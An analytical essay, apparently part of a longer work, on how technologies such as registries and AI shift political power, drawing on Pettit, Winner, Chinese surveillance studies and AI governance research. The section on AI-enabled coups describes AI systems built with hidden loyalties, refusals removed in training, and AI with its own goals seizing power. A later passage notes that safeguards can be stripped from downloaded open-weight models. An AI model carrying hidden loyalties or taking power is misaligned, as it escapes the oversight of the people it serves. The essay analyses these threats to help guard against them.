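In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with their lives at will, even if that person never does. He calls this domination, and it is one explanation of what is wrong with slavery, however well masters treat their slaves. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but has to hope that the master stays kind, and will probably take care to keep him in a good mood.

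On this view, the central registry may be bad even if no dictator ever comes to power. Suppose a minister can look up anyone's medical records without giving a reason. A journalist who has been treated for depression might decide not to write about the minister, even if the minister has never threatened her and doesn't know she exists. A calculation that counts harm only when somebody abuses the records would leave out this effect.

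Someone who judges by results could account for the caution and dependence each registry causes in ordinary times by subtracting, say, 5 from the value of the central registry and 1 from that of the local one. At a 5 percent chance of seizure, the local registry would now come out ahead, 86 to 85. But this may not satisfy people who share Pettit's view. They think being at another person's mercy is a wrong in itself, and the adjustment still lets a government make up for it with faster pension payments.

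Domination depends on rules as well as equipment, because it requires that someone can interfere *at will*. A minister who needs a judge's permission to see a file, and who leaves a record of every search, has less of this power than one who can browse freely. So the central registry doesn't have to create domination, but it makes the rules matter more and increases the temptation to change them.

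Dispersing power doesn't necessarily prevent domination, either. In the American South before 1965, local officials controlled voter registration. In Mississippi, a county registrar could ask a black applicant to explain a section of the state constitution and then reject the explanation for any reason or none. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests there and allowed the federal government to send its own examiners. In two years, the share of eligible black residents of Mississippi registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent. Black voters were freer because the federal government had taken some power away from local officials.

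The main objection to this answer is that it is too broad. Almost any government with an army could in theory do what it liked to its citizens, and so could a large enough group of neighbors. If every such possibility counts as domination, nearly every technology that helps people act together is bad. Pettit would reply that power counts as domination only if nobody effectively checks it. But courts and elections are more effective in some countries than in others, so people would still have to estimate how likely those checks are to fail, and the estimates would be uncertain, as in the registry example.

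### Public consent

These answers leave open who should make the decision. Suppose a panel of experts picked the better registry and imposed it in secret. Many people would object even if they agreed with the choice.

If new technologies are like laws, as Winner argues, it matters who chooses them. His examples include food additives, pesticides, highways, dams and new weapons. He observes that the people who make such decisions differ greatly in how much power they have and how well they understand what is at stake. In *Democracy and Technology* (1995), the American political scientist Richard Sclove turned this into an argument for public consent. He argued that citizens in a democracy should be able to help decide the basic structure of their society, including its technologies, because they are part of that structure.

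Sclove begins with the Spanish village of Ibieca, which got running water in its houses in the early 1970s. Families gradually bought washing machines, and women stopped meeting to scrub laundry at the village washbasin, where they had exchanged news and had some influence as a group. Few people would want to go back to carrying water, but the villagers had changed their community without discussing it, because each family had decided only about its own plumbing.

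The best argument for requiring consent is that the people who will live with a technology have a right to help choose it, just as they have a right to vote on a tax. They may also know things that experts don't. For example, people refused a pension because of a clerk's error could tell the designers of a registry a lot about what goes wrong.

But people can consent to something bad. An elected Congress approved the American interstate highways in 1956, and planners then ran many of them through black neighborhoods. A majority may vote for a central registry because its members don't expect a future dictator to use it to find them. The people who would suffer most may be too young to vote, or not yet born. A technology can also do good without anyone voting for it, as many medicines have.

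Consent therefore works better as a condition on how a country chooses a technology than as a test of whether it has chosen well. In the same way, a legislature can pass a cruel law by a proper vote, and a ruler can impose a wise one by decree. Requiring consent for every new device would also be impossible, and it would favor old technologies, since nobody gets to vote again on the ones already in use. The requirement makes most sense where a technology would be hard to remove and would affect people who can't decline to use it, as with a national registry.

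### Judging control and judging adoption

A dangerous technology can be politically objectionable even if strict control over it is justified, though its defenders sometimes argue otherwise. Strict rules about who can launch nuclear weapons are right as long as such weapons exist, but the need for those rules is a reason against building the weapons.

Suppose, for another example, that a technology brings benefits worth 50. With loose control, theft and accidents cause harm of 100. Strict control reduces that harm to 10, but the guards, secrecy and lost freedom add another 45. A country that already has the technology could also dismantle it, which would leave the country 20 worse off than if it had never built it.

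| Choice | Value compared with never adopting (invented) |
|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 |
| Adopt, with strict control | −5 |
| Adopt, then dismantle | −20 |
| Adopt, with loose control | −50 |

Once the technology exists, strict control is the best choice left. Someone who opposed adoption can therefore consistently support strict control afterward, and defending that control does not show that adoption was wise. The facts are the same in both decisions, but the alternatives are different.

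Ayres and Winner expected to hear arguments from necessity once plutonium was in use, and in this example those arguments would be correct. But it would be a mistake to use them to defend the original decision, or to cite them when the next country is deciding whether to build.

Strict control can also stop being justified. If the cost of dismantling fell from 20 to 3, the country should dismantle the technology. Something like this happened with chemical weapons. For decades, the countries that had them needed guarded depots and a good deal of secrecy, but only because they kept the weapons. Most governments then agreed in a treaty to destroy their stockpiles, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared.

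Two things can weaken the argument against adoption. First, the control a technology requires may do little harm. Pilots of passenger aircraft have to obey air traffic controllers, and hardly anyone thinks this is a serious reason to give up flying. Second, a country that refuses a technology may still have to live with it. If a hostile neighbor is going to build a weapon anyway, "never adopt" no longer has a value of 0, and it may be worse than adopting the weapon under strict control. That argument is often correct, but it is also convenient for anyone who already wanted the weapon, so it needs evidence about what the neighbor is doing.

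### When people disagree about politics

A socialist, a libertarian and a conservative could all accept that the central registry strengthens the national government. The socialist may welcome this because it helps the government tax the rich and find poor people who need help. The libertarian may dislike it for much the same reason. The conservative may want a strong state but also want towns and churches to look after their own members. More research on what registries do might not reduce their disagreement.

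In many disputes about technology, people mostly agree about how it shifts power but disagree about whether that is good. People who defend end-to-end encryption and people who want to restrict it mostly agree that it takes power away from the police and anyone else who wants to listen in, because only the sender and the recipient can read a message. In the United States, some people value private gun ownership because it makes citizens harder to rule by force, while others are more afraid of their armed neighbors than of the government.

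Calling a technology "democratic" or "authoritarian", as Mumford did, only hides the disagreement about whether what it encourages is good. Shared values don't settle that disagreement either, because people can all agree that a good society has both freedom and security and still rank the two differently. Standards for ethical AI have the same problem.

The registry example can at least help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose two voters both put the chance of seizure at 10 percent and agree on every other figure except the benefits of a central registry. One values them at 110 instead of 100 because she cares more about getting help to poor families. For her the central registry wins by 90 to 84, while for the other voter it loses by 80 to 84. Better evidence about coups won't settle their argument, but it might if they agreed about the benefits and put the chance of seizure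 at 5 and 10 percent.

Disagreement about which tendencies are good doesn't by itself show that the answer is only a matter of preference, though some people conclude that it is. People disagreed for a long time about whether slavery was wrong, and those who defended it were mistaken. But anyone who is confident about politics should remember that many intelligent people are just as confident of the opposite.

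People with very different politics have reason to oppose a technology that would let a government stay in power permanently, because it endangers everyone who might one day be out of power. Neither socialists nor libertarians should want the other to have it. Both may accept a rule that a government registry can't record party membership, for instance, even if they disagree about taxes. They also have reason to prefer technologies that a later government can alter or remove, since each side would like to be able to undo the other's mistakes.

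This agreement has limits. People who expect to win every future election may not see the danger, and people who believe their opponents will destroy the country may prefer to take the risk. The agreement also doesn't help much with ordinary disputes where either choice would be easy to reverse, such as whether a town or a ministry should keep medical records. Voting is a reasonable way to settle those, although the losers can still think the majority chose badly.

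### Blame for makers and users

In *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, Peter-Paul Verbeek (2014) recalls that audiences asked him at least once a month, "So you really think we should blame cars for traffic accidents?" They worried that people could escape responsibility by blaming things. Pitt makes a similar complaint when he defends the neutrality of technology.

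Verbeek answers that technologies help shape the choices people make, and that hardly anyone believes artifacts are moral agents in the way that people are. An ultrasound scan can show expectant parents that their child may have a disease, which presents them with a decision about abortion that their grandparents never faced. The parents still make the decision, but other people chose what the scan would measure and when doctors would offer it. Those people are easier to hold responsible once others have noticed the effect of their choices.

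Judging a thing is different from blaming someone. When an inspector says that a bridge is dangerous, she gives people a reason to close it and to ask who designed it, who skipped the repairs and who kept it open. Nobody would have asked those questions if she had said only that bridges are neutral and that drivers should be careful. Similarly, saying that a registry makes persecution easy doesn't excuse the official who orders the persecution. It raises further questions about the people who built the registry without safeguards.

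A more serious worry is who will get the blame. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, compare Pitt with the philosopher David Morrow. Morrow argues that technologies change people's behavior by making some goals easier to reach and others harder, so they can do good or harm regardless of what their users intend. One of his examples is social media, which can draw people into habits they never chose. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi say Morrow's view puts most of the responsibility on designers. They prefer Pitt's view, which puts it on users, societies and institutions, partly because focusing on designers may hide what everyone else did.

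Designers are not the only people responsible for the harm an artifact does, but this isn't a good reason to deny that the artifact can be bad. Blaming one person doesn't make another less guilty. If a dictator uses a registry to arrest a minority, he is fully to blame. The clerk who printed the list knowing what it was for is also to blame, and so are the engineers who ignored a warning and the legislators who never asked who could search the files. Each of them may blame the others, which is a good reason to settle their duties before anything goes wrong.

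What designers, users and institutions owe depends on what they could have known and done. Van de Poel and Kroes say that designers should try to foresee how people will actually use an artifact, then watch what happens and improve the design, although they can't predict or control every use. Heyndels thinks this duty is especially strong for people who create new technologies that many others will use. Users and institutions have duties too. A ministry that buys a registry is better placed than the registry's programmers to know whether the police have abused such records before.

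These duties can also grow as technology improves. Miller observes that judges once decided sprints by eye, which was acceptable because nobody could do better. Soon after photo-finish cameras became available, a responsible judge had to use one. If engineers can make a registry record every search at little cost, a government that leaves this feature out has made a choice, and has to answer for it if somebody misuses the files and nobody can find out who.

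## Whether AI favors concentrated or dispersed power

People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will concentrate power or spread it, because both governments and citizens can use it. A government that wanted to misuse its population registry once needed clerks to read the files. AI software can now read them and match their photographs against pictures from street cameras. Similar software lets a single citizen search thousands of government contracts for signs of corruption.

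In this debate, AI mostly means machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The term covers facial recognition, censorship filters, and large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program and answer questions. A claim about one of these technologies may not apply to the others.

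### What kind of artifact AI is

Several writers place AI near the atom bomb, among the technologies Winner calls inherently political. In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) apply his idea to government. They argue that AI creates a need for data, expertise and infrastructure, which encourages partnerships with private companies. A ministry that can't build its own system has to rely on a firm that can. They worry that this moves power from the state to its suppliers. A technology can therefore weaken a government without giving its citizens more say.

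In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, the sociologist Gina Neff (2025) argues more broadly that AI as companies now build it is anti-democratic in four ways: it centralizes control, it feeds an ideology of unchecked growth, its promoters put efficiency before accountability, and it gives its owners power that nobody checks. The second and third points are about how people sell AI. Neff illustrates the ideology of growth with the British government's promise that AI will revive the economy, but a government with other priorities could buy the same software. She also hopes that workers will resist and modify AI tools and that people can build more accountable ones. That hope would make little sense if AI strictly required unaccountable power, so her argument is best read as claiming that AI is strongly compatible with such power, or as a claim about the present industry.

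Jürgen Geuter, who writes as tante, makes the strongest claim, calling AI a fascist artifact. According to a reply by flyingpenguin, *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, he means that AI is fascist by nature, whoever uses it. Geuter relies on the British management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and he points to military targeting software, investors who demand freedom from regulation, and image generators that reproduce racism. The reply cites Cybersyn, a central computer system that Beer designed in the early 1970s to coordinate the nationalized economy of Salvador Allende's Chile. It argues that, by Beer's maxim, Cybersyn was socialist because socialists ran it, and that the politics of AI likewise depends on who operates it.

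The reply also offers counterexamples, including Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities trained on data they had the right to use. Anyone can run it on their own machine without reporting to a company. This refutes the claim that a language model requires a fascist order, or even a private owner. But the universities trained Apertus on a national supercomputer with thousands of specialized chips. flyingpenguin remarks that a three-man crew could fire the Davy Crockett, a small American nuclear weapon of the 1960s, although only a state could make one. The same is true of AI to a lesser degree, since a village can run Apertus but couldn't have trained it.

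A more moderate view is that AI is like a road network, which can connect people to jobs or cut off a neighborhood, depending on where planners put it. In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2024), the law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks AI helps everyone do what they already wanted to do. In his examples, AI helps a foreign intelligence service write disinformation without native speakers, and helps a candidate who can't afford advertisements run against a rich incumbent.

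Even if Persily is right, helping everyone can still change who has power. Suppose AI lets each person do ten times as much work. A ministry with 1,000 officials gains the equivalent of 9,000 more, while a protest group with ten members gains 90. But AI may help beginners more than experts. In *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, Etzioni cites a study of customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and most of the gain went to the newest and least skilled. That narrowed the skill gap among workers, but the company still decided who got the assistant and what to do with the savings.

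Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union thinks the question is still open. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it reminded him of Orwell's tank, a weapon so expensive that it suits despots. By August 2025, he saw some hope that language models would turn out more like muskets (Stanley 2025, *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*). He suggests watching whether training a good model remains a project on the scale of a particle collider, whether people can run good models on their own hardware, and whether open models continue to do well.

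Stanley's approach has the advantage that people can check it against facts. The history of canals, crops and weapons suggests four things to look at: who controls the bottlenecks, how much the technology costs to get, how easily rulers can monitor people, and how many supporters rulers need.

### Who controls the chips

The clearest bottleneck is hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Many developers rent their computing from cloud companies, and Neff reports that two American firms control 55 percent of the world's cloud capacity. She traces this concentration to the 1990s, when Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, saw how fast the internet was growing. Amazon began with books and went on to sell computing to other businesses, using its early lead in one market to help pay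 for a strong position in the next.

Governments have begun to use the bottleneck in chip supply. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some Chinese companies have reportedly got around the limits by renting computing power in data centers abroad, though a foreign government could order those data centers to cut them off.

Control over chips gives one government real power over another country's industry, but less than a canal keeper has over a farmer. A farmer without water loses the crop within weeks, but an AI company that can't buy new chips keeps the ones it owns and the models it has trained. Anyone who has downloaded one of its published models can also keep using it.

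The companies that own the leading models also control access to AI. Stanley fears that nearly everyone will come to depend on a handful of these companies. They could shape what people learn by choosing which biases to correct, and could record what people ask. They could also refuse to serve customers they disliked, as credit card companies have refused to process payments for some legal businesses.

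AI companies have already limited who can use their models to some extent. When OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, people had to apply to use it, and the waiting list lasted until November 2021. A company can also reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for organizations it has vetted. This is reasonable, because a model that helps a hospital find holes in its software could help a criminal find them too, but it means a private company decides which hospitals qualify.

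### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

Orwell's rule about cheap and expensive weapons doesn't fit AI well, because training a model and using one cost such different amounts. The hundredth tank costs almost as much to build as the first. A language model may be very expensive to train, but copying it costs almost nothing, and the main expense after that is the hardware to run it.

Training the most advanced AI models now takes a very large organization. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and companies have since trained models with far more computing power. Developers can match last year's best models for much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that the final training run of the model it released in December 2024 cost under $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. On Stanley's first test, then, leading models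 look like tanks, while a university or a medium-sized company could train slightly less advanced ones.

His other two tests have more hopeful results. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that other people can run and alter the models. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. A laptop can run a small one that translates or summarizes documents. The strongest ones need several data-center chips, which a newspaper or a trade union could rent but few people have at home.

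A lag of a few months matters more for some tasks than others. A reporter searching city contracts for fraud loses little by using an older model, because the contracts don't change in response to the search. In a contest, such as breaking into a defended computer network, the side with the newer model may find a flaw before the other side does. Open-weight models therefore spread many ordinary abilities widely, but they don't necessarily give anyone the means to resist a government or company that has a better model.

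They also depend on someone continuing to publish them. A company can stop when openness no longer suits its business, and a government can tell it to stop. Copies people have already downloaded will still work but gradually become outdated.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measured evidence that AI helps rulers control people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether local authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest.

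They used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases by police and other security agencies from makers of facial recognition software. One 2018 contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang Province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

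Security agencies bought more of this software after unrest in their prefecture, an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

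Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or heavy rain affected whether people in a particular place protested too, for reasons unconnected with police budgets. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

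Testing whether facial recognition reduces protests was harder, because the places with the most unrest bought the most software. Simply comparing places with and without it might have suggested that it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually goes with unrest, and checked whether that link was weaker where the police had already bought a lot of AI. An extra standard deviation of past purchases weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public bodies outside security, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect either, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect fewer protests in modern, well-run cities.

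These results are fairly strong given how little governments publish on the subject, but they have limits. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result met only a loose standard of statistical significance. The software seems to have weakened the response to conditions that favor protest, but it made almost no difference in average weather. Police forces that bought it may also have changed in other ways, for instance by recruiting more informers. And if those forces were better at keeping protests out of the news, the count of protests would be too low where there was most AI. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities don't generally censor news of local unrest, and that the patterns were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

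They also found that the purchases helped the industry. In the two years after a company's first security contract from a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, a 49 percent increase, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation in AI can strengthen each other. But they don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its success in AI.

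In a 2023 follow-up paper, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Countries that imported the Chinese systems also tended to have declining institutions, but a government that is already becoming more repressive has reason to buy surveillance technology, so the imports may be a result of the decline.

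### How censorship damages a censor's software

A camera can record people's faces whether or not they support the government, but their opinions are harder to collect because people who fear punishment hide them. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. The more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the fewer useful examples it has for training its software.

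In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang tested this with an AI experiment and censorship data from China. The censorship software became less accurate as repression increased, and it lost the most accuracy during political crises, when a government would most want it to work. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that adding more of the same data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who could say what they thought, did. Free speech in one country can therefore make censorship in another more effective.

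Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful about this remedy. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he thinks foreign posts are only partly useful to a censor because people on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat use puns and code words that rarely appear on Western sites. Both views can be true, since foreign data could improve a filter noticeably and still leave it worse than it would be in a country where people spoke freely. Law also advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that they don't give censors new examples of coded language.

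Filters work well when officials know what to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality that never arrived. But in 2022 people protested against strict Covid rules by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for a filter to find.

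For this reason people still do much of the work. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists "no human in the loop" among the features that modern surveillance and censorship systems share. But in Law's account of China, software makes the first pass and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. Newer language models may handle slang better than the filter in Yang's experiment, but they can't learn a code word before anyone has used it.

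Censoring data also affects the output of software trained on it. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and compared it with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government regularly blocks. The two associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. The Baidu version might please a propagandist, but it would badly mislead an official trying to find out what citizens think. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts point out that developers in democracies also train models on Chinese text, so the problem extends beyond autocracies.

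### Rare dissidents and false alarms

Even with honest data, software used to find dissidents will flag many people who aren't dissidents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of everybody else, or about 10,000 people. Officials can reduce these false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more of the real opponents.

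Better software might be more accurate, and accuracy matters a great deal here, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

| Accuracy | Real threats caught, of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | about 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 99.9 percent | about 10 | 1,000 | 1 percent |
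| 99.99 percent | about 10 | 100 | 9 percent |

Police could question 110 people much more easily than 10,010. They could also use cheap software for the first scan and more careful methods for the people it flags. Some rulers also don't much mind frightening innocent people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's better argument is that people change their behavior in response to the software. Once citizens know what it looks for, they leave their phones at home or change their slang, and the software becomes less accurate again. Local officials also distort the data, hiding trouble or exaggerating threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. These problems would remain even with much better software, although nobody knows how severe they would be.

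Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that AI is much better at recognizing somebody the police already have on file than at guessing who might become a dissident. This helps reconcile their argument with the evidence from *AI-tocracy*. Police who photograph a crowd can match faces to identity records without predicting anybody's opinions. In Henan Province in 2022, officials reportedly stopped bank customers from traveling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. This also required no prediction, only a list of depositors and control of the codes.

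Identifying people doesn't always make them obey. Iran's government installed cameras to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them. The cameras also didn't prevent a nationwide uprising in January 2026. The government survived the uprising by shooting protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Dividing control of a surveillance system among many bodies does not necessarily make it accountable. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including license-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a predictive policing platform in China. They found the same features that make abuse possible in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected sharp differences. These features, which appeared in different combinations,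 included police access to data collected for other purposes and human checks that users ignored. Centralized systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, so many bodies shared responsibility that it was hard to hold any of them to account. All six were surveillance or policing systems, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI in general.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

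In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament, but members of the elite unit they were counting on refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with little help from others. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. A small group could do without most of these people if AI systems became better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in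 an established democracy. They see three particular dangers: a leader might openly have AI systems built to obey him personally, somebody might hide such a loyalty in systems that other people trust, or a few people might have sole access to the most powerful models.

There is a little evidence that AI can already replace some of the people rulers rely on. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. A department with fewer patrol officers has fewer people who might hesitate to break up a crowd. But AI is still far from replacing soldiers. When Iran's government was in danger in 2026, it used armed men, including foreign militias, and at present any government in that position would have to do something similar.

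Soldiers' refusal to obey has never been a reliable protection. In 1989 enough Chinese soldiers obeyed orders to clear Tiananmen Square, and the Iranian forces fired too. But a ruler who can't be sure his soldiers will obey has to be careful about what he orders, and he would lose that reason for restraint if machines replaced them. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes a writer who makes the same point, that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be.

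Another reply is that developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Such a system might protect people better than soldiers do, since soldiers can be coerced by threats to their families. But whoever controls its training could remove the refusal, perhaps without anyone noticing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want rules against using AI for coups, audits to look for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies. These measures resemble the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which keeps any one person from launching them alone.

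Using AI to seize power would also be risky for a would-be dictator. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that the dictator would have to trust the AI systems to hand over power, and couldn't easily use other people to control them. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup might give them a chance to take power themselves. This risk might deter someone who understood it, though people who attempt coups are often willing to take risks.

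Some people expect AI to weaken dictators instead. Truex mentions a Wall Street Journal editorial titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism" and the argument that chatbots are hard to censor. But Chinese companies have released chatbots that avoid questions about Tiananmen Square. Users sometimes trick them into answering, but most people don't try very hard to get around censorship, as the experiment with students in Beijing showed.

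### Systems that change after release

Moses's overpasses have stopped the same buses for about a century. Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that a bridge can discriminate this consistently only because it is stable, and that it's a mistake to think of social media algorithms in the same way. TikTok's main feed, for example, learns from what each person watches and changes what it shows next, which changes what the person watches after that. Its political effects come from this process rather than from a fixed design. Longo and Coeckelbergh accept that platforms also have more durable features, such as rules about what users can post.

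AI systems can change through data and use, but their owners can also change them on purpose, which raises a plainer question of power. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its owner, xAI, said somebody had made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Whoever did it altered what a very large number of people read, without touching their computers, and the company reversed it just as easily.

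Winner argued that people have the most freedom of choice about a technology when they first introduce it, and this was true of Moses's bridges. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers keeps that freedom for as long as the system is in use. Its users may lose theirs, because a school or ministry that has organized its work around the system will find it hard to stop using it.

Inspecting a chatbot is also less useful than inspecting a bridge, because the chatbot's owner can change it afterward. Thomas Campanella could measure the parkway bridges in 2017 and learn something about decisions from the 1920s, but a researcher who tests a chatbot for political bias in March can't be sure that the results still hold in April. In Pettit's terms, the owner may dominate the users, since it could change the system at will and they might not notice.

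The same flexibility makes mistakes easier to correct. If a court finds that a hosted system discriminates against disabled applicants, the owner can fix it for everybody in a day, whereas fixing inaccessible buildings has taken decades. But a government can also order a change for bad reasons, and the owner would have trouble claiming that the change was technically impossible.

An open-weight model is more like a bridge in this respect. After people have downloaded it, the publisher can't alter their copies, so a newspaper that relies on one doesn't have to worry that the model will start favoring the publisher's friends. But if the model turns out to give good advice on making a biological weapon, the publisher can't recall the copies. Anyone with the skill can also change their own copy, for example to remove its safeguards.

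People who rely on hosted systems can ask for some of the protection a stable system gives, such as notice of changes, the right to stay on an older version, and a rule that no employee can alter the system alone. After the incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check them, but outsiders can't see how the company has changed the model's training.

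## Whether an AI system can be fair and still unethical

Outsiders who inspect an AI system usually ask how often it makes mistakes, whether it makes more of them about some groups than others, and whether anybody can explain its decisions. Researchers in AI ethics call these properties accuracy, fairness and transparency. Their critics say a system could do well on all three and still be wrong to use, because of the power it gives some people over others.

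Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford University, made this criticism in the title of a one-page article in Nature, *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power* (2020). Suppose a landlord buys software that predicts which applicants would pay rent late. An auditor could check whether it is equally accurate for men and women. Someone who took Kalluri's advice would ask whether landlords can now turn people away more easily, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

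Choosing a measure of fairness can be a political decision. Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, the software catches 90 percent of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. If the first group includes 100 wanted people, the police will get about 190 alerts, of which 90 are correct. If the second includes only 20, they will get about 118 alerts, of which 18 are correct. The error rates are equal, but 47 percent of alerts are correct for the first group and only 15 percent for the second, so an auditor could call the system fair or unfair depending on the measure. Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal argue in Stanford Social Innovation Review that treating fairness as a matter of code and metrics insulates it from democratic scrutiny. This example supports their argument, since a vendor could choose the measure without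 telling the city that buys the cameras.

Still, taken literally, the title goes too far, because unequal errors shift power too. In 2020 Detroit police arrested a black man, Robert Williams, after a false facial recognition match and held him for thirty hours. He told an officer that the man in the picture was somebody else. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, the computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026) quotes the officer's reply: "The computer says it's you." If such software is wrong more often about black people, they will more often have to prove their innocence. Fairness is therefore part of the question about power, and people disagree about what else is.

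### Nasi's criterion and a hard case

The question in Kalluri's title, how AI shifts power, leaves open which shifts are good. Nasi (2026) offers one answer in *When is AI democratic?*, arguing that AI is democratic when it redistributes power and makes relations between people more symmetrical. He starts from participatory democracy, the view that citizens should take an active part in decisions in every area of life. He would examine both how people make AI, including who owns and governs it, and what it does in places such as schools and hospitals. A system could be democratic in one respect but not the other, for example, if a cooperative built software democratically and then used it to monitor its cleaners.

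Face search engines are a hard case for this criterion. Police forces have long been able to compare a stranger's photograph with their records. Websites such as PimEyes now let anyone who pays upload a photograph and find other pictures of the same face. In 2020 an activist in Portland, Oregon, was building a similar tool to identify police officers who had covered their names at protests. This looks like redistribution, since it gives citizens a power that the police already had. But in 2024 two Harvard students connected PimEyes to a pair of camera glasses and found out the names of strangers on the subway, and a stalker could do the same.

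A face search engine is symmetrical in one sense, because any two strangers can look each other up. But a woman walking home alone may have much more to fear from a man learning her address than he has from her learning his. Nasi could reply that he means people's actual power over one another, not their equal access to a website. That is reasonable, but his criterion then gives conflicting verdicts on the same search engine, because the engine makes protesters more equal to the police and victims less equal to their stalkers. He needs a way to decide which effect matters more.

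Symmetry also can't be all that matters. A town where everybody could identify everybody else would have very equal relations but no privacy. Sania and colleagues studied fragmented surveillance systems and found that spreading a power among many bodies doesn't make them answer for how they use it. Nasi's criterion for democratic AI may still be correct, since something can be democratic and bad.

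### Facial recognition with equal error rates

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, marks a few points on it, adjusts it to a standard position and converts it into a list of numbers. The typical system da Hora describes reduces a street scene of about two million pixel values to 512 numbers. The software measures how close these are to the numbers for another photograph, and the people running it choose how close counts as a match. If they accept looser matches, they will catch more wanted people and also stop more innocent ones.

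In US government tests, the software produced more false matches for women of African descent than for Eastern European men, da Hora reports. Even if engineers removed every such difference, at least three objections would remain.

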